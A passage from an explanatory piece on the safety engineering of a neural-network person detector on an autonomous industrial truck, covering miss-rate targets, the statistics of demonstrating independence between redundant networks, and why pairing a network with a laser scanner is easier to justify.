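The protective stop is allowed to miss about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the people it encounters. Two independent networks could achieve this if each missed 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, which the team could demonstrate for each network with about 17,000 encounters without a miss. But this works only if the correlation between their misses is also as low as about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, demonstrating that takes about 90 million encounters, almost as many as the 100 million needed to test the complete system directly.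 In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that experiments on conventional programs can't justify assuming independence at very high reliability.

### Where a trained model is worth using

The truck's builder should therefore use the scanner for the protective stop wherever it is acceptable for the truck to stop for any object. The network can then make the truck more efficient by steering around people early, so that the scanner rarely has to stop it. An error by the network causes a delay, and the builder doesn't have to prove an error rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for the network.

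The network can also add to the scanner's protection. It might stop the truck for an arm at chest height, above the scanner's beam. If the network can request additional stops but can't cancel the scanner's, a missed arm leaves the truck no more dangerous than it was without the network. The builder would need to limit false alarms but wouldn't have to claim any risk reduction for the network. If the network could cancel a stop because it had classified an object as a pallet, it would again have to meet all the requirements of the safety function.

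Sometimes the hazard analysis requires the extra protection. Suppose one person in 1,000 is in a position that the scanner can't detect. To meet the target of 3 × 10⁻⁸, the network may miss at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ of those people, and demonstrating this takes about 100,000 encounters without a miss. The fleet meets 600,000 people a year, but only about 600 of them would be in such positions, so collecting the evidence from ordinary driving would take about 167 years. However, the team knows what the scanner can't detect, so it can stage or simulate those encounters in a large but feasible test programme.

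This works because engineers can describe the scanner's blind spots in advance. With two neural networks, nobody can list which people the first will miss, so the team doesn't know which encounters to stage for the second. A network paired with a well-understood conventional sensor is therefore easier to justify than two networks, even if the two networks find more people in tests.

The crouching worker in front of the pallet remains the hardest case, because the network alone has to recognise the hazard. A slower approach, a bumper or a fence around the loading area would probably cost less than proving that the network meets SIL 2. If none of these is practical, the builder can use monitors and redundant models to reduce misses, but the measurements so far support improvements of perhaps two- to fourfold, and a network that misses one person in 1,000 would need to improve by a factor of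 more than 30,000.
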